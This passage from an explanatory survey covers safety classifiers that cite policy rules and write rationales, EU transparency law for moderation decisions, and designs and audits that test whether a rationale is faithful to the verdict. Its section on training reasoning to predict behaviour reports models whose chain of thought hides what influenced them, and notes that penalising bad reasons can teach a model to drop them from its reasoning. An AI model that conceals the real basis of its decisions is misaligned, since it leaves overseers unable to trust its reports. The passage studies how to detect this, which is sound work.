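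It is uncertain whether these findings apply to model-written rationales. A message that an account is too new tells the user exactly what to change. But the forum's rationale tells the user not to describe refugees as vermin, which she hasn't done. If she quotes an insult again to condemn it, the classifier will remove that post too. The number of later removals is therefore a fairly good test of a rationale, since it falls only if users can learn from the rationale how the classifier behaves.

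Perceived fairness is a weaker test. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues in which pointing users to general community guidelines made a deletion seem less fair. That is some evidence for being specific, but it doesn't separate the effect of citing a rule from the effect of the rest of the reason. Cai, Patel and colleagues (2024) also used an online experiment to study how explanations affect perceived fairness and justice, in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*. Neither experiment settles whether a model-written reason seems fairer when it names the rule.

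A convincing rationale could also make a wrongful removal seem fair, and a user who believes it may not appeal. Researchers should therefore separate correct from mistaken removals when they measure perceived fairness, as they should when they study reviewers. A helpful explanation would make it easier for users to accept correct removals and contest mistaken ones.

### Policy writers who revise the rules

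Policy writers have a new reason to read rationales, because rewording a policy can now directly change a classifier's verdicts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) argues that policy experts and machine-learning teams, who often collaborated little in the past, must therefore work together more closely.

Suppose a historian on the forum quotes wartime propaganda that calls a group vermin. One run of the classifier allows the post because the historian is obviously not endorsing the insult. Another removes it because she never expressly condemns it. The policy writer can tell from the verdicts only that the case is difficult, but can see from the rationales that the runs disagree over the words "in order to condemn it" in rule 4. The writer can then decide whether the rule should also allow quotation for teaching or reporting.

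Majumdar and colleagues collected models' explanations and policy quotations for Bluesky posts, including posts that the models had allowed. They found two models on opposite sides of a dispute, one citing a definition and the other its exceptions. A policy writer could use this finding to decide which passages to compare. But the models gave these quotations after deciding, so the quoted passages may not have caused the disagreement.

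Disagreements can also come from missing facts rather than wording. The annotation instructions for *RuleSafe-VL* distinguish policy statements with several incompatible interpretations from cases where a missing fact could change the outcome. If the forum's moderators can't tell whether a post is sarcastic, rewriting rule 4 may not help them. A rationale that names the missing fact could spare the policy writer a pointless revision.

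This use is plausible, but so far there is little evidence for it. To test it, researchers could give two groups of policy writers the same unclear policy and the same disputed posts. One group would see only the conflicting verdicts, and the other would also see the rationales. After both groups revised the policy, new annotators could apply each version to fresh posts. The researchers could then compare how often the annotators agreed with one another and with what the policy writers had intended.

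## Reasons that the law requires and platforms publish

In the European Union, a platform that removes a user's post usually has to tell the user why. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation that is in force (EUR-Lex, 2026), requires this explanation, which the Act calls a statement of reasons. All but small platforms must also send a version to a public database, where researchers can read it.

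### What a statement of reasons must contain

In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 17 applies to every hosting service, meaning one that stores what its users provide. It covers removals, demotions, stopped payments and suspended accounts when the service acts because it considers the user's content illegal or in breach of its terms and conditions. The service must give the user the statement no later than the date of the restriction. Mass commercial spam is exempt, as are cases where the service has no contact details for the user.

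If the forum fell under the Act, its statement about the bus post might contain the following.

| What Article 17 requires | The forum's entry | Where the forum gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Post removed everywhere, permanently | Forum software |
| The facts and circumstances relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the content | The post describes refugees as vermin; nobody reported it | Rationale and forum software |
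| Any use of automated means to find the content or decide on it | Automated detection and decision | Forum software |
| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | Rule 4, because the post denies refugees' humanity | Policy citation and rationale |
| How the user can seek redress | Complaint, outside dispute body, court | Standard text |

The policy citation and rationale fill the entries that take the most work to write. With a classifier such as CoPE, which returns a single digit, the forum would have to write those entries by hand or use a template.

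Under Article 17, the information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and must reasonably allow the user to use the routes for redress effectively. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the Act gives no benchmark for this standard, so platforms largely decide for themselves how specific to be. Classifiers that write rationales could make the standard more demanding in practice, because a platform whose system produces a reason for each post can hardly argue that a template was the most specific statement possible.

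The duty doesn't cover everything a safety classifier blocks. When a company's classifier stops a chatbot's reply, the user didn't provide the blocked text, so Article 17 doesn't seem to apply.

### A justification or an account of the process

Article 17 mainly requires a justification. The service must explain why it considers the content incompatible with the ground it cites, and someone could write that explanation from the post and the rule without knowing anything about the model. The service must also disclose that it used automated means, but it need not describe how the model produced its output.

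However, the statement must give the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", which, read strictly, requires a true report of what influenced the decision. Under that reading, the forum's entry would be false even if it had described the post correctly, because the classifier relied on the word "vermin" appearing next to the name of a group. On a looser reading, the service only has to give the facts that bring the post under the rule. This fits the purpose of helping users seek redress, but it would let a service list facts that had no influence on the decision, which is hard to reconcile with "relied on".

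In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) describes court rulings on public bodies that support the stricter view. US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and in 2020 the Supreme Court treated reasons supplied later as suspect. The EU's Court of Justice requires EU institutions to disclose the reasoning they followed. These rulings apply to platforms only by analogy, since platforms aren't public authorities. They also depend on an official having had reasons at the time, and a classifier that picks its label before writing its rationale may have no earlier reasons to compare the rationale with.

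The Act's appeal procedure fits the looser reading better, because it tests the outcome. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to consider that the content is neither illegal nor against its terms. The user who wrote the bus post could therefore win by pointing to the exception in rule 4, much as the merits-only view of judicial reasons would suggest. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the platform can't fully automate it. She can also go to court or take the dispute to a certified independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind either side.

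These rules on complaints and dispute bodies don't apply to micro and small enterprises, although Article 17 does. A small forum would have to give its reasons but wouldn't have to run a complaints system.

An appeal on the merits wouldn't help the user whose insult the classifier removed because of her dialect, since her post does break rule 4 and the forum could uphold the removal. Article 14 requires services to apply their restrictions objectively and with due regard to users' fundamental rights, and a classifier that treats dialects differently might well violate that duty. But her statement of reasons would cite only rule 4. Under Article 15, larger services must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools at least once a year. These indicators provide evidence about the system rather than a single case, but Article 15 doesn't require a breakdown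 by dialect.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an account of what the system did. As Brandes notes, it gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. This still falls far short of requiring a faithful explanation. A company could explain that a model scored an application and an employee approved the score, but not say which details of the application produced it.

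The right is unlikely to cover an ordinary removal. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, the right applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and migration among the areas Annex III covers, but doesn't mention content moderation.

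Under the amended *Article 113*, the AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the parts that the EU postponed that summer. But the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III, including those that classify a system as high-risk, don't apply until 2 December 2027. It is unclear how much practical use the right in Article 86 has before then.

Regulators may learn more than users. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems integrated into very large online platforms, and can require companies to provide information. If these powers cover a platform's safety classifier, the AI Office could ask for test results that a user has no right to see.

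### What platforms put in the public database

The European Commission launched the DSA Transparency Database in September 2023. On 16 November 2026 it listed more than 4.7 billion statements of reasons, according to Brandes.

The largest platforms gave few specific reasons at first. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from 19 to 28 November 2023, when only very large platforms had to submit them. More than half came from Google Shopping and 17% from TikTok. Platforms cited a breach of their own terms of service in 99.8% of the statements and illegality in 0.2%.

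Some of this 99.8% of restricted content may have been illegal, because a platform's terms can prohibit illegal content too. A platform that relies on its terms doesn't have to establish which country's law applies. Amazon, for example, cited German packaging law in 4.7% of the statements it classed as breaches of its terms.

The form has one mandatory free-text field, for the facts and circumstances the platform relied on. Google Shopping entered the same paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, listing the kinds of information it considers, such as website quality and account history. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that the decision followed an investigation on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts, to say that the item violated the terms of use.

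Other fields were sometimes more informative. Google Shopping named "promotional overlay on image" as the ground in 37% of its terms-of-service cases, and TikTok named harassment and bullying in 33%. These entries resemble a policy citation without a rationale.

AliExpress was the main exception. Platforms marked 261,458 statements as concerning illegal content. AliExpress submitted about two thirds of these and gave specific explanations, mostly in Chinese, in 173,292, which was apparently nearly all of its share. It told one seller, for example, that a product resembled another brand's logo and could cause confusion. AliExpress also reported that most or all of its decisions were fully automated, so automation alone doesn't explain why the other platforms used templates.

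Even the structured fields are not entirely reliable. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The paper compared these records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the worst.

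Those studies describe the database's first months. Brandes took a more recent sample of one statement from each of 25 platforms, nearly all from 2 November 2026. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Twenty-four failed a stricter standard, which accepted only a factual statement about the particular item. The one that passed was about a browser extension that requested two permissions it didn't use. Another platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

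A language model graded these statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. Twenty-five statements also can't establish a rate for billions of them. But they show the same weakness that the earlier studies found, and they come from a wider range of services, including national marketplaces and a news site.

None of these studies examined the notices that users received, which may be more specific. Platforms must keep personal data out of the database, and the form has no field for redress information, which Article 17 requires in the user's notice. The database also leaves out the moderated content. If the forum submitted its statement about the bus post, a researcher would read that the post describes refugees as vermin but could not tell that the user was condemning the phrase.

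### Finding the clause afterwards

When a published reason is vague, another system could try to work out which rule the platform applied. Ranucci and colleagues took a step toward this in October 2026, though they studied rules and not individual decisions. Each statement in the database must name one of 17 categories, such as animal welfare or the protection of minors, and they examined how well these categories match what platforms prohibit.

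The study collected 447 English-language policy documents from 31 large services and split them into passages. GPT-4.1 received the categories, their official subcategories and 20 worked examples. For each passage, it named the categories addressed, quoted the evidence and summarised its reasoning.

One of the researchers labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. Across the 14 categories that name a particular kind of harm, the model assigned a category 57 times and the researcher 40 times, and 17 of these assignments matched. The model's precision was therefore 0.298 and its recall 0.425. Its accuracy was 94%, but a program that never assigned any category would have scored 96%, because most categories don't apply to most passages. The researcher had no legal training and nobody labelled the passages a second time, so some of the mismatches may not be model errors.

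The paper's stronger evidence comes from the form. Its catch-all category for other violations of the platform's terms has subcategories, including nudity and age restrictions, that overlap with more specific categories. Every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can often choose between two accurate labels. The form may therefore cause some of the vague reporting. The researchers recommend adding a required field for the kind of rule, such as a rule about harm or about who may hold an account.

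However, they probably overstate how common the catch-all is. In places they treat the 99.8% from Kaushal and colleagues as the share of statements in that category, but that figure comes from the field that records whether a decision rests on the law or on the platform's terms. A statement can cite the terms and still name a specific category of harm.

Other researchers have tried to explain individual statements. Ranucci and colleagues describe one system that uses language models to explain a statement by retrieving sections of the platform's terms. They describe another that links TikTok's statements to the most relevant clause. Tools like these could help a user prepare an appeal, but they can't show why the platform acted.

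Suppose the forum's statement said only "hateful content". A language model with access to the forum's rules would probably select rule 4 and could write a convincing reason. It would write much the same reason whether the classifier had applied the rule, the classifier had reacted to the word "vermin", or a moderator had clicked the wrong button, because it has the statement and the rules but no record of the decision. It may even cite a clause for a decision that wasn't based on one. Ranucci and colleagues cite research in which one platform's written terms accounted for only a fraction of its removals.

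### What a record of the decision should preserve

The reason a platform acted on is preserved only if someone records it at the time of the decision. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and a reader can use it and the items it cites to explain the decision, see how far it reaches, repeat it (or learn why nobody can) and challenge it. He derived ten questions from these four uses and applied them to the database's form and to the 25 statements.

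| What the record should answer | Can the form carry it? | Full answers in 25 statements |
|---|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter open to question? | No | 0 |
| What material did the decision use? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 |
| What is the outcome, where and for how long? | Yes | 25 |
| What does the outcome not establish? | Partly | 0 |
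| What has to remain true for it to stand? | No | 1 |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

Under the stricter standard, each 7 falls to 1 and the 1 falls to 0.

A policy-reading classifier could supply some of the missing answers. If its chain of thought shows uncertainty about the exception in rule 4, the forum could record that. The forum would have to keep the post, the exact policy text, the model version and the settings so that someone could repeat the decision. It should also record that a rerun might give a different verdict.

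More fields don't guarantee better answers. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three invented records and ran them through the basic format check of a record system he had designed earlier. The check rejected the 51 versions that were missing a required section and accepted the other 113, including those with blank answers. Three further checks caught the rest, but he had written them with these kinds of defects in mind. Even after software has found the empty fields, a reader has to judge whether the remaining answers are specific enough to use.

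Neither software nor a careful reader can tell whether a record is true from the record alone. Brandes rewrote one record so that a divided vote on a label appeared unanimous, and the false version passed every check. Exposing the change would require a separate record, such as the voting system's log.

A wrong decision is much easier to correct when the record of it is truthful. In another of Brandes's examples, a rule covers only changes made to a medical trial after it has begun to enrol patients. The system applied the rule even though the record gives a start date later than the change. A reader who compares the dates can find the mistake.

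## Designs that tie the verdict to the cited rules

If a cited rule played no part in the decision, better records can't fix that. Some researchers have therefore changed how the classifier decides, or how it learns to generate explanations, so that the stated reason is more closely connected to the verdict.

### One question per rule

A rule-by-rule classifier answers separate questions about each rule, and ordinary software computes the verdict from the answers. For the forum's rule 4, one question could be whether the post describes a group as less than human, and another whether the user quotes that language to condemn it. If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the software removes the post and cites rule 4.

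*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for checking AI agents, which may have to follow hundreds of rules at once. Its 4-billion-parameter model reads the conversation and the agent's reply once, then evaluates each question independently. For each question, it returns probabilities for yes, no and not applicable, with no written reasons. On one high-end graphics processor, it answered 1,000 questions about a text of roughly 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds.

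On DynaBench, a set of 543 dialogues with about 14 rules each, a dialogue counted as failing if the model found that it broke any rule. The model reached an F1 of 0.885, compared with 0.731 for DynaGuard-8B, which gives one verdict on all the rules together. Each dialogue that broke any rule broke exactly one, and the model ranked that rule first 97.6% of the time. A much larger model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 0.922 when it read all the rules at once. The best result, 0.946, came from having the small model pick the three rules most likely to have been broken and Gemma judge only those.

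Because the model answers each question separately, adding rules can't make it miss a violation it would otherwise catch, but it does create more chances for a false alarm. If the model had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of 14 rules, independently of the others, it would fail 13% of harmless dialogues.

Someone also has to turn the rules into questions. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which wrote about three questions for every two rules. When they gave an earlier version of their model one question per rule, its F1 fell from 0.850 to 0.727. If the questions left out rule 4's exception, the classifier would consistently enforce the wrong rule.

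A list of checks that must all pass can't express a rule with exceptions. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack et al., 2026) converts a written rule into a tree of small checks on an image, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Its example is a casino advertisement with a cartoon mascot. The advert was allowed under the older British advertising code because it didn't appeal more to children than to adults. The 2022 code forbids any strong appeal to children unless the advertiser has taken steps to mitigate it. The new tree checks for strong appeal without mitigation, so the verdict changes to forbidden without retraining.

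This system reached an F1 of 69.0 for identifying which of Meta's Community Standards an image broke. The strongest competing method scored 59.5, and the same underlying model scored 26.6 when it was simply given the rules as text. False violations fell from 12.1% to 2.0%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to replacing alarming rule text with neutral checks on what the image shows. Their system can't reason from precedents, and it inherits any gaps in the written rules.

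### Sound logic with a wrong finding

Computing the verdict this way guarantees entailment because the verdict always follows from the answers, but the answers can still be wrong. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) make this distinction for a system that labels chatbot training data. A language model records attributes of each user prompt and reply, such as the topic and whether the user wants step-by-step instructions. Eight fixed rules then classify the reply, for example as a justified refusal or as harmful compliance.

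Anyone can recompute the result from the stored attributes without running the model again. An operator can also check the rules in ways that wouldn't work on a paragraph of reasoning. Lyu and Rahmani used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules can give conflicting results. Counting all 5,120 possible combinations of attributes showed that no rule covers 476 of them.

But judged against the most common answer among six human raters, the model wrongly marked 43 prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions. It was right about this attribute only 76% of the time, and the rules are applied in the same way even when an attribute is wrong.

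Pitis and colleagues found a similar weakness on 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits, where their model missed about 19% of the violations, mostly with high confidence. Of the calls that contained violations, 84.7% had one or more flagged. If people had reviewed the 30% of calls with the least certain verdicts, that figure would have risen only to 87.4%. They recommend the system for monitoring and for referring cases to a stronger reviewer, but advise against letting it enforce rules alone.

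The individual answers may also be unfaithful. The forum's slur classifier could answer yes to the first question whenever "vermin" appears next to the name of a group, and no to the second because it can't recognise condemnation. Its log entry for the bus post would read "dehumanises a group: yes; quoted to condemn: no". This entry is more useful to a moderator than the original rationale, which ignored the exception, because she can see that the second answer is false. But an engineer still couldn't learn from it which word triggered the removal.

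Rule-by-rule classifiers also pass one test of policy dependence automatically. If the operator deletes rule 4, the model is no longer asked that rule's questions, so the rule can't cause a removal. Passing this test doesn't show that the model follows the wording of the questions. To test that, the operator has to change what a question means and see whether the answers change accordingly.

### Arguing both sides first

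A classifier that generates an argument for only one verdict may omit an exception that would overturn it. ARBITER, the classifier in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, first generates the best case that a user's prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, in up to 24 tokens each. It then compares the two cases in up to 40 tokens, selects one and outputs its label. If the label is unsafe, it also copies the words in the prompt that it cites as evidence.

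The same base model wrote the training arguments without access to the correct label. This avoids the problem with GuardReasoner's teacher, which had to justify a label it was given. However, the researchers then set the winner to match the correct label, even when the model's comparison had favoured the other side. Some training examples therefore probably included a comparison that favoured one side but named the other as the winner. This may help explain why ARBITER's comparison agrees with its final label only about 85% of the time.

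With the same training method, arguing both sides raised F1 by about one point on average over ordinary one-sided reasoning across nine combinations of training and test data. ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a version without reasoning.

To test faithfulness, the researchers deleted the evidence words from prompts that ARBITER had correctly labelled unsafe, and ran it again. The average probability of "unsafe" started at 0.99 and fell by between 0.44 and 0.81, depending on the training and test data. The cited words clearly affected the label. But the researchers didn't delete other words as a control, and deleting the harmful part of a request often makes the request harmless. Any competent classifier would then change its label, however it had reached the original one. The test also covers only the quoted words, so it doesn't show that the two arguments influenced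 the verdict.

ARBITER uses a fixed, general definition of unsafe content and cites words from the prompt as evidence, without rule numbers. To adapt it to a platform's policy, one would need to have the two sides argue over particular rules and exceptions. For the bus post, arguing for "safe" would at least require looking for a benign reading, which should bring up the exception in rule 4.

### Training reasoning to predict behaviour

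Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the prediction test of an explanation into a training method. For influences that the researchers plant themselves, it works as follows:

1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as the user's own opinion about the answer.
2. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
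4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
5. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely, and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

The researchers repeat the last four steps for up to six rounds. They tested gpt-oss-120b, the model that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard is built on, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Before training, the simulator detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed, and afterwards it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

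In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model noted her opinion and answered no, giving as its reason that eating the doughnut was a minor matter, without disclosing that her view had influenced it. After training, it still answered no, but wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would adjust its answer to match her view.

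The method is much weaker outside such cases. Hase and Potts summarise detection as the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced ones that it correctly leaves unflagged. For cues that argue against an answer, this score rose only from 53% to 57%. For ordinary variations of a question, with no planted cue, the simulator's accuracy improved by about two points, in some tests only because the model's answers had become more predictable. Training on cues didn't carry over to ordinary variations either. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually changed by no more than one or two points.

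Hase and Potts didn't test the method on safety classifiers, but an operator could adapt it by pairing an insult in standard English with the same insult in a dialect. If the model removed only the dialect version, training would reward reasoning that identified dialect as a factor. Penalising bad reasons teaches a model to leave them out of its reasoning. The operator would still have to think of dialect beforehand, because the method trains on influences that someone has chosen to vary.

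### Marking the words that count as evidence

Smaller models can give a simpler explanation by marking words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a classifier with 22 to 304 million parameters. It takes 8 to 15 milliseconds to label a prompt safe or unsafe and mark the words that support an unsafe label.

The marked words are less closely tied to the verdict than this output suggests. LEG converts the prompt into internal representations and passes them to two separate components. One combines them into a verdict, and the other labels each word. Both learn from the same representations, but the verdict component never receives the word labels.

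Islam and Surdeanu therefore tested the connection by masking the words that LEG had marked most confidently. On one dataset, masking three words cut the F1 of the 86-million-parameter version from 86.5 to 40.4. On another, F1 fell only from 87.1 to 77.0, so the verdicts there relied more on the rest of the prompt. As with ARBITER, the test did not compare these results with the effect of masking other words.

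The training labels for the words came from GPT-4o-mini. Islam and Surdeanu asked it once why a prompt was safe and once why it was unsafe, and kept the words it picked only if it identified the correct label both times. These labels agreed only moderately with one human expert's word choices (kappa between 0.44 and 0.55), mostly because the expert marked longer phrases.

In a stricter design, the verdict component would receive only the marked words. The rest of the text could then affect the verdict only by influencing which words the model marked. For the bus post, such a classifier would have to mark both "vermin" and the words of condemnation to reach the right verdict. A moderator would still have to work out which rule the marked words break and why an exception fails to apply.

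### An audit of 1,000 invented decisions

An operator can combine the checks from earlier sections to test any classifier that cites rules. In a fictional example, the forum audits a log of 1,000 removals, each with a cited rule and a rationale.

Moderators first compare each rationale with the policy, the post and the verdict. The operator then reruns the classifier, changing one thing at a time. Ten of the removals cite a rule that doesn't exist, and they count as failures in any check that requires a real rule.

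| Check | What should happen | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the cited rule | It exists | 990 exist |
| Compare the rule with the post | It applies as the rationale states | 870 apply |
| Compare the rationale with the verdict | The verdict follows | 970 follow |
| Rerun with nothing changed | The verdict stays the same | 40 change |
| Delete the cited rule | The verdict changes, unless another rule forbids the post | 430 change |
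| Remove the cited feature from the post | The verdict changes, unless the post breaks a rule in another way | 820 change |
| Reword the cited feature but keep its meaning | The verdict stays the same | 210 change |
| Change a detail the rationale doesn't mention | The verdict stays the same | 70 change |

Rerunning the classifier on identical inputs changed 4% of verdicts, so about that much of each result could be noise. Changing an unmentioned detail altered 7% of verdicts, while rewording the cited feature altered 21%. This suggests that the classifier often reacts to particular words. It might, for example, remove a post that says "vermin" but allow one that says "an infestation".

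Deleting the cited rule gives a result that is harder to interpret. Suppose rule 2 forbids threats, and a post calls refugees vermin and threatens to burn down their hostel. If the cited rule is rule 4 and it is deleted, the post still breaks rule 2, so a classifier that follows the policy perfectly should still remove it. An unchanged verdict therefore doesn't show whether rule 4 mattered to the original decision.

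The moderators therefore list every rule that forbids each post, and the operator deletes all of them together with the cited rule.

| Removals | Number | Change when the cited rule goes | Change when every applicable rule goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other rule forbids the post | 650 | 400 | 400 |
| Another rule also forbids the post | 340 | 30 | 190 |
| The cited rule doesn't exist | 10 | – | – |
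| Total | 1,000 | 430 | 590 |

The pass rate rises from 43% to 59%. The 30 changes in the second row are errors, because another rule still required removal. More seriously, the classifier still removed 400 posts that no remaining rule forbade. For those posts, it probably relied on what it had learned in training.

Deleting a rule can also affect other rules that depend on it. *RuleSafe-VL* records relations between rules, such as when one rule must be met before another applies, or when one rule changes how severe a violation has to be. If rule 4 contains the definition of a protected group that rule 5 uses, deleting rule 4 also weakens rule 5, and a changed verdict might be due to rule 5 instead. The operator can avoid this by keeping the definition and deleting only rule 4's prohibition.

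The largest gap in pass rates is between the content test and the policy test. Removing the cited feature changed 820 verdicts, but removing every applicable rule changed only 590. At least 230 removal decisions therefore passed the content test and failed the policy test. In those cases, the rationale cited a feature of the post that affected the verdict, but the verdict didn't depend on the cited rule.

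Separate checks can also have high pass rates even when far fewer removals pass all of them. For example, of 1,000 removals, 870 pass the check that the rule applies, 970 that the verdict follows, 590 that the verdict depends on the policy, and 820 that it depends on the cited feature. Based on these totals alone, between 250 and 590 removals could have passed all four checks. The operator should therefore keep the results for each removal, not just the totals.

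The whole audit takes about 5,300 extra runs. At eight seconds each, roughly what gpt-oss-safeguard-20b needed at low effort in the Capital One tests, they would take about 12 hours if run one at a time. The moderators' reading and the 3,000 edited posts would probably cost far more than the computing. With a rule-by-rule classifier, the operator could skip deleting rules and checking that the verdict follows from the cited rules, since the design settles both. The operator could spend that time checking individual answers and changing what the questions mean.

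When a single removal is under appeal, one changed verdict is weak evidence, because 4% of verdicts change even when nothing else changes. The operator should run the original and each altered version perhaps ten times and compare how often each leads to removal.
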